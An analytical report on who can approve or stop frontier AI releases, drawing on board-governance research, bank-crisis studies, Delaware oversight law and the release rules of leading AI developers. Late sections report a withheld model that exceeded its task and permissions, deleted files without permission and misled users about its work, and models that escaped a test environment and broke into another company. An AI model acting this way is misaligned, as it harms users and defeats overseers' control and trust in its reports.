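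A board that has the right to approve deployments also needs the power to dismiss the chief executive. Without that power, the chief executive has little reason to give directors honest information about a deployment or to respect their refusal.

### Two reviewers instead of one

Requiring a second approval prevents some bad decisions and some good ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this tradeoff in organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. It compares a hierarchy, in which two reviewers must both approve a project, with a polyarchy, in which either can approve it alone.

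Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of sound releases and 30% of unsound ones, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Sound releases approved | Unsound releases approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 30% |
| Both must approve | 90% × 90% = 81% | 30% × 30% = 9% |
| Either may approve | 100% − (10% × 10%) = 99% | 100% − (70% × 70%) = 51% |

If the executives are the first reviewer and the board is the second, an approval right reduces the share of unsound releases that get through from 30% to 9%. It also raises the share of sound releases that the company refuses from 10% to 19%.

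Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common unsound releases are and how much harm they do. Let u be the share of proposed releases that are unsound, D the average harm from releasing one of them, and G the average benefit of a sound release. The second approval stops a further 21% of unsound releases and 9% of sound ones, so it does more good than harm when:

u × 21% × D > (1 − u) × 9% × G

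If one proposal in ten is unsound, D has to be about four times as large as G to justify requiring the board's approval. A minor update that could do only about as much harm as good doesn't need that approval, but a model that might help someone start a pandemic clearly does. Society also loses less from requiring a second approval if executives can improve a rejected release and try again, because the benefit is then only delayed.

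The calculation assumes that the board would catch mistakes that the executives missed. This is less likely if both read the same file. Suppose that in a fifth of unsound releases the tests failed to reveal the danger, so the file looks just like that of a sound release. Each reviewer approves 90% of these and 15% of the other unsound releases, which still makes 30% overall. If both must approve:

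(20% × 90% × 90%) + (80% × 15% × 15%) = 18%

The company now approves twice as many unsound releases as it did when the reviewers' mistakes were independent, and it still refuses 19% of the sound ones. If the board copies the executives' decision, its approval has no effect on which releases go ahead.

A board can also reduce errors through its own voting rule. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require. If five directors are each as accurate as the reviewers above and judge independently, the results are:

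| Votes needed out of five | Sound releases approved | Unsound releases approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 99% | 16% |
| Four | 92% | 3% |
| Five | 59% | 0.2% |

A committee that requires three or four votes blocks more unsound releases than a single reviewer and approves more sound ones. Requiring a unanimous vote blocks almost every unsound release, but also two-fifths of the sound ones. These results, too, depend on members judging independently. If the danger doesn't show in the file for a fifth of unsound releases, a committee that requires four votes approves about 19% of unsound releases instead of 3%. In that case, better tests would help far more than extra directors.

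The same figures show why it matters what silence means. Suppose executives decide first, and the board finds time to examine only 60% of the releases they send it:

| Board's power | Sound releases that go ahead | Unsound releases that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval right | 49% | 5% |
| Veto | 85% | 17% |

A board without time to examine everything is too cautious if it has an approval right and lets too much through if it has a veto. If it had the time, the two powers would give the same result.

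### Competent boards in Germany

In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) used the financial crisis to test whether knowledgeable directors keep a company out of trouble. They examined the backgrounds of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. German supervisory boards oversee the managers and are separate from them. Hau and Thum asked 14 yes-or-no questions about each member's education, financial experience and management experience, such as whether the person had ever worked in a bank. Each "yes" earned a point, and a board's score was its members' average.

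INSEAD Knowledge reports that state-owned banks lost about three times as much on average as private banks, whose boards scored about three times higher on financial competence. Many board members at the state-owned banks were political appointees who had no banking experience and could hardly have questioned managers about complex mortgage investments.

Twenty-nine banks in one crisis are a small sample, and state ownership could have led to losses in other ways. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, reviewed later research from many countries and found that most studies link competent boards to better results. They admit that this isn't direct evidence of causation, but consider a causal link very plausible. Most of the studies measured profits, however, and a board can make a bank more profitable without making it safer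 for anyone else. Two of the studies, which covered several countries, found mixed effects on risk.

Germany has required bank boards to have the necessary knowledge and experience since 2009. Hau and colleagues scored the boards of the 17 banks that remained in their sample in 2023 and found that they had improved only slightly. The regulator had rejected very few candidates because the law defines expertise too loosely to give it much power to reject them.

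### Experts who accepted the risk

By contrast, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse once it began.

An earlier draft, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2012), found that the results weren't due to powerful chief executives choosing experts who would approve whatever they wanted. The experts seem to have supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. Becht and colleagues add that banks planning to take more risk may have recruited experts to help them do it, in which case the experts didn't cause the increase.

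The German and American results can both be right, because directors may approve a risk either by mistake, when they don't understand it, or knowingly, because shareholders gain. In the worked example, an expert director who works only for shareholders will estimate the chance of disaster correctly and still vote to release now, because that earns the company more than a delay. Expertise helps a board find the option that best serves its goal, so it protects the public only when that goal includes the public's interests or when the danger also threatens the company.

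### Independent boards in the crisis

Reformers often recommend independent directors, who don't work for the company and so have less reason to please its chief executive. *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) studied 296 large financial firms in 30 countries and found that firms with more independent boards had worse share returns from January 2007 to September 2008. The paper counted directors as independent if they weren't full-time employees.

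Becht and colleagues suggest that independent directors may have responded more readily to shareholders who wanted higher profits, and so encouraged risk. But Erkens and colleagues tested this explanation and found no sign that firms with more independent boards had taken more risk before the crisis. They did find more risk-taking at firms where investment funds and other institutions held more of the shares.

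Once the crisis began, firms with independent boards raised more money from shareholders than other firms did, when share prices were very low. This made the firms safer for lenders at the existing shareholders' expense. When Erkens and colleagues left out the firms that had raised money, the link between board independence and poor returns was no longer significant.

Shareholders lost money partly because boards had made their firms less likely to fail. Firms that raised more capital were less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis than similar firms. The public would want the board of an AI developer to be similarly willing to accept a loss for shareholders to protect other people. But these directors acted after the danger had become obvious, and a release decision comes before that point, so the evidence doesn't show that independent directors prevent a company from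 taking the risk in the first place.

A director can be independent of managers but still influenced by shareholders' interests. An outside director who owns shares, or whom shareholders can replace, may be free to contradict the chief executive and still want the most profitable release. A director who has never worked at the company also depends more on others for information than one who works there every day.

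### The standing of the risk officer

Boards learn about danger mainly from employees, so it matters whether the employees responsible for risk have any power. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied this at 72 of the 100 largest American bank holding companies, combining six facts about each company into an index. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was a senior executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

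Many risk officers had little standing. Between 1995 and 2010, a typical company had a risk officer in about 80% of years, but that officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about 20% of years. In roughly 70% of cases, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured the risk of large losses by how far a company's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days each year. Companies whose index was one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% smaller losses on those days in 2007 and 2008, and fewer bad loans. Over the whole period, the same difference in the index was associated with 5% to 13% smaller losses. Becht and colleagues note that the most important part of the index was the risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, which suggests that the officer's power matters more than simply having one.

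A cautious bank might both take less risk and give its risk officer more authority, without one causing the other. To account for this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture. The link between the risk officer's authority and lower risk remained. Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain all of it, but they accept that the effects of risk appetite and the officer's authority are very difficult to separate.

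They also found that the banks with the largest losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk controls than other banks in the following years, and didn't strengthen them any faster.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee of directors. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer, who reports to both the chief executive and the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the law as a natural experiment to test whether these requirements made banks safer. Using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, it compared banks that the law had forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it.

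Neither comparison showed that a risk committee or a risk officer reduced risk, and one found weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but apparently for other reasons. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have treated the new posts as a nuisance, while others may have felt safe enough to take more risk once someone was monitoring it. The comparison around the size limits provides little evidence about the very largest banks.

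The two studies are compatible. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much authority risk officers had, whereas the law required only that they exist and meet certain conditions. A bank can comply by appointing someone whom traders ignore. It can also leave the post empty for a time. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive.

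### What happened at Lehman

Lehman Brothers had a chief risk officer and limits on how much risk its traders could take. Becht and colleagues cite the official report on its bankruptcy, in which the lawyer Anton Valukas found that senior managers routinely exceeded the limits and disregarded the risk managers' concerns. In 2007 Lehman removed its chief risk officer and the head of its bond business, reportedly because they opposed its growing holdings of risky investments that would be hard to sell. The bank failed in September 2008. A British parliamentary inquiry heard a similar allegation that another bank, HBOS, had made its risk officer redundant for questioning how much risk it was taking.

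Lehman's risk officer identified the danger, as the job required, but the people whose plans the officer opposed also controlled the appointment, and they removed the officer. Such a removal also discourages successors from objecting, because they learn what happened to the last person who did.

An approval right at an AI developer would have the same weakness if the chief executive could dismiss whoever writes the risk assessment. A simple protection is to require the board's consent before anyone dismisses the head of risk, cuts their pay or moves them to another job. The board should also hear from that person in private before it votes. Directors would then learn of any attempt to remove a critic, which would warn them that something might be wrong.

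This protection works only if the board wants the warning. Lehman's directors knew that the bank was taking more risk to grow, and they supported the strategy. Valukas concluded that there was no viable legal claim against them for failing to supervise those risks.

### What American courts expect of directors

American law requires only limited oversight from directors. Delaware's courts have recognised a duty of oversight since a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings.

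For years, almost every lawsuit over this duty failed at an early stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 Delaware Supreme Court decision, was an important exception. In 2015 Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off over a third of its staff. A shareholder sued the directors for failing to supervise food safety.

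According to the lawsuit, Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems to directors. Managers had received several worrying test results in the years before the outbreak, but the board's minutes showed no sign that directors had heard about them. The company replied that it had followed government food rules and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The court thought this insufficient because the directors themselves had to try to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

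Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a sensor. The shareholders who sued said that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't discuss it regularly, and that employees had no way to bring safety complaints to the board. They also said that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem and didn't seriously consider grounding the aircraft until after the second.

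In September 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the claim against Boeing's directors to continue. They settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to changes such as adding a director with aviation safety experience. Neither this case nor *Marchand* reached a trial, so the courts ruled on the assumption that the shareholders' account was true.

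A court would probably regard the safety of frontier models as mission critical for a company that sells little else. Its directors would be wise to make a committee responsible for safety, put it on the board's agenda regularly and require staff to report serious test results to the board. The Boeing case also suggests that directors should keep monitoring a model after its release and be ready to withdraw it.

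But the duty concerns how directors inform themselves, and it doesn't require them to reach a safe decision. Directors who read a full report, discuss a 2% chance of disaster and vote to release the model have probably met the duty. It also doesn't require them to have the right to approve releases, since they can supervise safety and leave every release decision to the executives.

Shareholders also have to show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because judging business risk is part of a director's job. In 2022 it dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to break into the networks of customers, including government agencies. The shareholders said the full board had gone more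 than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The judge criticized this but didn't find bad faith, partly because the board had assigned cybersecurity to its committees.

Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company, and insurers often pay it. People harmed by a model would have to bring a separate claim against the company itself.

### Boards that refuse too much

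Researchers know much less about boards that block sound projects, because a rejected project usually leaves only a line in the minutes and nobody can observe what it would have earned. Bank failures are easier to study because they leave accounts, lawsuits and official inquiries. Counting refusals doesn't help much either, since a board that has never refused a release may be approving everything without thought, or executives may bring it only what they know it will accept.

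Indirect evidence from banks is fairly reassuring about whether strict controls make companies timid. *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, by Baugh, Ege and Yust, studied banks that disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls between 2005 and 2017. These banks were later more likely to have large losses and less likely to have large gains. If strict controls made banks timid, banks with weak controls should have been more likely to have large gains. Ellul and Yerramilli likewise found that companies with stronger risk management earned more on their assets, particularly during the financial crisis, and that their shares did no worse in ordinary years.

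Neither study examined board approval, and well-managed banks may be good at both control and profit. These controls protect the bank from its own mistakes, so shareholders benefit from them. A board that protected the public from harm the company would never pay for would sometimes have to refuse profitable releases. We can't estimate from bank evidence how often such a board would be wrong.

Like drug regulators, directors may still be too cautious because they fear blame for a harmful product. The duty of oversight shouldn't make them much more cautious, because they can satisfy it by staying informed, without refusing anything. But fear of lawsuits may lead them to ask for more and more reports, which also takes time.

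Waiting for a board meeting can be costly even if the directors then approve the model immediately. If a board meets once a quarter, a model that is ready on a random day waits about six weeks on average. If that model would bring society $6 billion a year, the wait costs about $700 million. A company can avoid most of this cost by letting a small committee meet at short notice, with a deadline for either deciding or saying what further evidence it needs. A missed deadline shouldn't count as approval, because executives could then get a model approved by submitting it when directors are busy.

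A developer can also require its board to give written reasons when it refuses approval, including what would change its mind. Engineers then know what to fix, and directors find it harder to refuse out of vague unease. The board can later check its reasons against what happened, for example after a competitor releases a similar model. If the board refused because it feared frequent, visible failures and the competitor's model has none, it was probably too cautious. But if it refused because of a 2% chance of disaster, a year without one is only weak evidence that it was wrong.

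## Who can stop a release at the leading AI developers

At the leading AI developers, executives normally decide whether to release a model, and a release they approve goes ahead unless a board stops it. But Anthropic requires the consent of both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust for any release that it justifies largely by pointing to the risks competitors already pose.

The table shows who has a say in releases under each company's published rules. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI reflect frameworks published in 2025.

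| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | If that body does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone he designates | Safety and Security Committee | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic, most releases | Specialists and internal reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic, if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | The same | The same, with the consent of the board and the trust | Board or trust | Release waits |
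| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An internal council | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Release goes ahead |
| Meta | Research, product and specialist reviewers | A leadership team | Chief executive and board | Release goes ahead |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Chief executive and board | Release goes ahead |
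| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | SpaceX's chief executive and board | Not stated |

Most of the powers to overrule executives come from ordinary company law, which lets directors give them orders and dismiss them. OpenAI has gone further by agreeing with a public official that a named committee can halt a release.

### OpenAI's committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

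At OpenAI, Sam Altman or someone he designates decides on each release after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may not be reappointed.

A memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general on 27 October 2025 explicitly authorizes the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Executives therefore can't answer the committee simply by showing that the model passed its tests, which is useful when the tests or thresholds may be wrong.

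The memorandum also requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. In the worked example, directors following this rule would ignore the extra $0.5 billion the company earns by releasing now and would delay the release. OpenAI would also find this rule harder to drop than an internal policy, because it made the promise to the official who supervises charities in California.

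The committee can block a release, but OpenAI doesn't need its approval, so customers get the model if the committee doesn't act. The committee could still order OpenAI to withdraw the model later, though this would achieve little if OpenAI had already published the weights.

The foundation also has a financial interest in releases. Its 26% stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion at the company's October 2025 valuation. The foundation can spend that wealth only on charitable purposes, but its directors may still want it to grow.

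### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's board and trust normally receive a Risk Report only after executives have approved it. Their consent is needed, however, when the report relies on what GovAI calls marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. A stricter rule is sensible here because a company can easily argue that its competitors have already done the same thing, and that argument is hard to check. But the executives who approve the report also influence how much it relies on that argument, so they could avoid needing consent by defending the same release on other grounds.

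In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. This lets trustees get a second opinion that doesn't come from shareholders, but they still can't delay an ordinary release until the review is finished.

Their main power is over the board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three. The founders do this through a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven founders, meaning any four of them, directs those votes.

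Four directors can outvote three, but only if they all agree. Suppose the founders' three directors always support a release, and each of the trust's four has a 70% chance of recognising an unsound one. If they judge independently, the chance that all four vote to stop it is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24%

If all seven directors judged independently with the same accuracy, a majority would stop the release 87% of the time. Real directors talk to one another, and one who has noticed a danger may convince the rest, so 24% is probably too low. Even so, a majority of seats doesn't guarantee control of a decision, particularly when the chief executive is present and knows far more about the model than the outside directors.

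The trust can't give orders to executives. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that it "could not remove the CEO or President", as quoted in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the same is true under the prospectus. Trustees who wanted to stop a launch against the board's wishes would have to replace some of the directors and then wait for the new board to act. If the launch were two weeks away, they would do better to try to persuade the directors they had already appointed.

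Anthropic intended the trust to work slowly. When it described the design in 2023, it expected trustees to stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy and focus on long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had an incentive to test models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first. The board would make the most important decisions, and a majority of its members would be accountable to the trust.

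### How Anthropic's trust could end

A trust that nobody could change might do harm if its members became incompetent or far too cautious. Anthropic therefore included ways to amend it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original ones:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
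- A large enough majority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The required majority grew over time.

NPR reports that, since the company's stock market listing, dissolving the trust has required the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over a release, founders and employees could together neutralise the trust's power. thezvi also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' help. Employees other than the founders have a special class of shares that carry votes only on certain matters, and the number they hold depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

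Because all seven founders must agree to dissolve the trust, any one of them can save it by siding with the trustees. But the trustees may give in before anyone calls a vote. If they thought six founders were ready to dissolve the trust and the seventh was wavering, they might let a doubtful release go ahead to preserve their influence over later ones.

The founders can also lose their power. If, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds their special share, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders' and employees' special shares then disappear. The process takes about 18 months, during which the company might release several generations of models. According to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups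 of directors serving three-year terms, an arrangement companies have often used to slow hostile takeovers.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies have something close to an approval right. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, staff write a safety case, an argument that the model is safe enough. Google makes the model generally available only after an appropriate governance body judges the case adequate. Google's own people sit on these bodies, including the AGI Safety Council. They may know the technology better than outside directors would, but they work for a company that wants to sell the model.

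Microsoft asks the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, to approve a recommendation from the staff who assessed the model. The recommendation must show that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could remove directors who overruled him.

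xAI's 2025 framework made a particular person responsible for each main danger, such as cyberattacks, but didn't name anyone who must approve a release. Elon Musk could presumably stop one himself. The Straits Times notes that the stock market listing of SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in his hands.

These four developers belong to companies that also run search engines, social networks or cloud services, or launch rockets. Their boards have much else to oversee, so directors are less likely to examine a particular model before its release. But these companies can also more easily afford to delay a release.

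### GPT-4 in India

What people do when a release is imminent matters more than how these rules are written, and a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how easily they can bypass a required approval. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, to approve powerful models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its search engine, Bing, in India without the board's approval.

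The test became widely known in June 2024, when former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described it to The New York Times. Microsoft at first denied using an early version of GPT-4, but after the article appeared, it confirmed that small tests had mixed in results from the model and that the safety board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand.

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had brought it up.

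The test needed the safety board's approval but went ahead without it, so the board's silence had the same effect as consent. The people running the test may have regarded it as an experiment and not a release. A rule requiring approval above a set number of users would have closed that loophole, and a software lock that blocked deployment until the board approved would have been better still. It isn't public who at Microsoft authorised the test or what evidence they had about the model's safety, and there is no sign that the test did serious harm.

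### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A year later, on 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the board's strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. The test in India was one of several incidents that had reportedly weakened the independent directors' trust in what management told them.

The dismissal is the best available test of whether a board can overrule the chief executive of a leading AI developer, although it wasn't a decision about a particular model. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

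On paper, OpenAI's directors were unusually free to act because, as TIME explains, they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. But after four of them dismissed Altman, Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and over 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The company had been about to reach a valuation of more than $80 billion, and that now seemed likely to collapse. When Altman returned, only one of the four directors kept a seat.

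The directors gave the public no example of what Altman had concealed, so employees had little reason to accept that his removal was necessary. A board can probably defend halting one release more easily, because staff would lose a launch rather than their leader, and the directors can point to a specific test result and explain what would change their minds. The power OpenAI's committee gained in 2025 is therefore more useful than it may seem, since its members no longer need to threaten the whole company to stop a single model.

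The committee would still find it hard to halt a launch that employees badly wanted, because directors depend on staff to carry out their orders and on investors to keep funding the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as CEO, then agreed to reinstate him within days after most employees threatened to quit.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public and gave it only to selected partners. Internal tests had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards against dangerous uses in hacking, biology and chemistry.

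It isn't publicly known whether the board or the trust voted on the restriction. Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for law and business at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay the release. If so, the trustees supported a cautious decision by management rather than forcing one on it.

The cost of withholding Mythos isn't public either. Anthropic gave up sales to ordinary customers for about two months, but partners had access in the meantime, and the later public release may have recovered some of the lost business. Anthropic's lead was short-lived. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

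Gadinis also pointed out that Anthropic made the decision when it thought it was ahead. A company in the lead can wait without immediately losing customers to a better product. Anthropic would probably lose much more business by waiting if it were two months behind.

The restriction was also a good choice because the people most likely to benefit from a tool that finds security flaws, the maintainers of the affected software, could start work while the public waited. Society therefore kept much of the benefit and avoided much of the risk. A board that could only approve or block the release would have had to give up that benefit or accept that risk.

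### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It sometimes went beyond the task or the permissions users had given it and didn't report well enough on the work it had done.

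Jain described a tradeoff between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from being lazy, or giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. Customers wanted both qualities. OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less lazy than earlier models but found that it did not stay within its instructions well enough.

CBS News doesn't report who made the decision or whether the Safety and Security Committee took part. Jain's statement suggests that management applied its own standard. The committee may still have had some influence, because executives who know that directors can halt a release have a reason to withdraw a questionable model first. Outsiders can't distinguish a committee that deters bad releases this way from one that does nothing.

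OpenAI hasn't said how much withholding GPT-6.1 Astra cost. It went without a new leading model for at least a month, and by late October thezvi judged that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best available and would stay so at least until OpenAI released 6.2 Astra. But selling GPT-6.1 Astra might also have lost OpenAI customers, because companies don't want an agent that deletes files without permission and then misleads them about what it did.

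The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how OpenAI would treat a catastrophic risk. An unreliable model is bad for sales as well as for the public, so even executives who cared only about profit might have withheld it. The decision also came one day before a White House meeting on AI safety, and after a summer in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would withhold a model that customers loved but that had a 2% chance of causing a disaster.

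Still, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave up immediate sales in 2026 without any public sign that a board had forced them to, which suggests that executives do not always release as soon as they can. Nobody has yet seen a board or committee at either company block a release that management wanted.

### The White House accord

At the White House meeting on 29 September 2026, executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft isn't among them.

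Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, and have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. The accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or exactly what they must test.

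The original document had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with the government on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to oversee the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
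| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

The commitment to hold a board meeting is weaker than the others. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies only "will aim" to hold one by that date.

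Committees may also have little to review at their first meetings. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the meeting, and an auditor hired on 31 December would have had a month to learn how the company works. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A committee could meet on time and approve a list of planned controls without seeing any audit results.

The accord doesn't give board committees the right to approve releases, or even to veto them. For a company that already has a safety committee, the main gain may be the auditor, who can tell directors things that executives would rather leave out. At companies where no board committee follows AI safety closely, a regular meeting about it would be a larger change. A written warning also makes it harder for directors to claim later that they knew nothing, which matters under their duty of oversight.

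### Critics and the developers' answers

Critics object that many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to control. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the arrangement protects the public better than earlier plans, under which the foundation would mainly have made grants.

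OpenAI has partly dealt with the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings but can't vote in them. Some overlap is useful because the foundation's directors need to know what the company is planning. Observing board meetings gives them most of that information without making them responsible for the company's commercial success.

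At Anthropic, by contrast, the trustees can't own shares in the company, but they have only indirect influence over a release. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The directors do have authority over the executives, and the trust will choose most of them, but directors with no scheduled decision to make may learn of a problem only after the launch.

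Some critics worry about who the trustees are. Frazier called the design "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Ben Bernanke, a more recent appointee, used to run the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in many areas, and expects Bernanke to help it anticipate AI's effects on the economy. A former central banker may well be good at questioning confident executives, but unless someone on the trust can also tell whether a test was any good, the trust must rely on the outside reviewers it can now request.

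The board has a similar weakness. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating and governance committee because the trust elects most of its directors, which makes it a "controlled company". KSL.com reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. This gives her a say in how the board that oversees her is run.

The stock market also puts pressure on Anthropic. Tallarita expects the share price to fall when the company makes a safety decision that costs it money, which would give investors a reason to complain. Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure. Anthropic has also warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, NDTV Profit reports.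 Shareholders who bought after reading that warning will find it harder to argue that a delay betrayed them.

The chief executive's promise doesn't bind him or his successor. Anthropic's current policy allows it to pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do. A board vote before each major release would make the promise depend less on one person.

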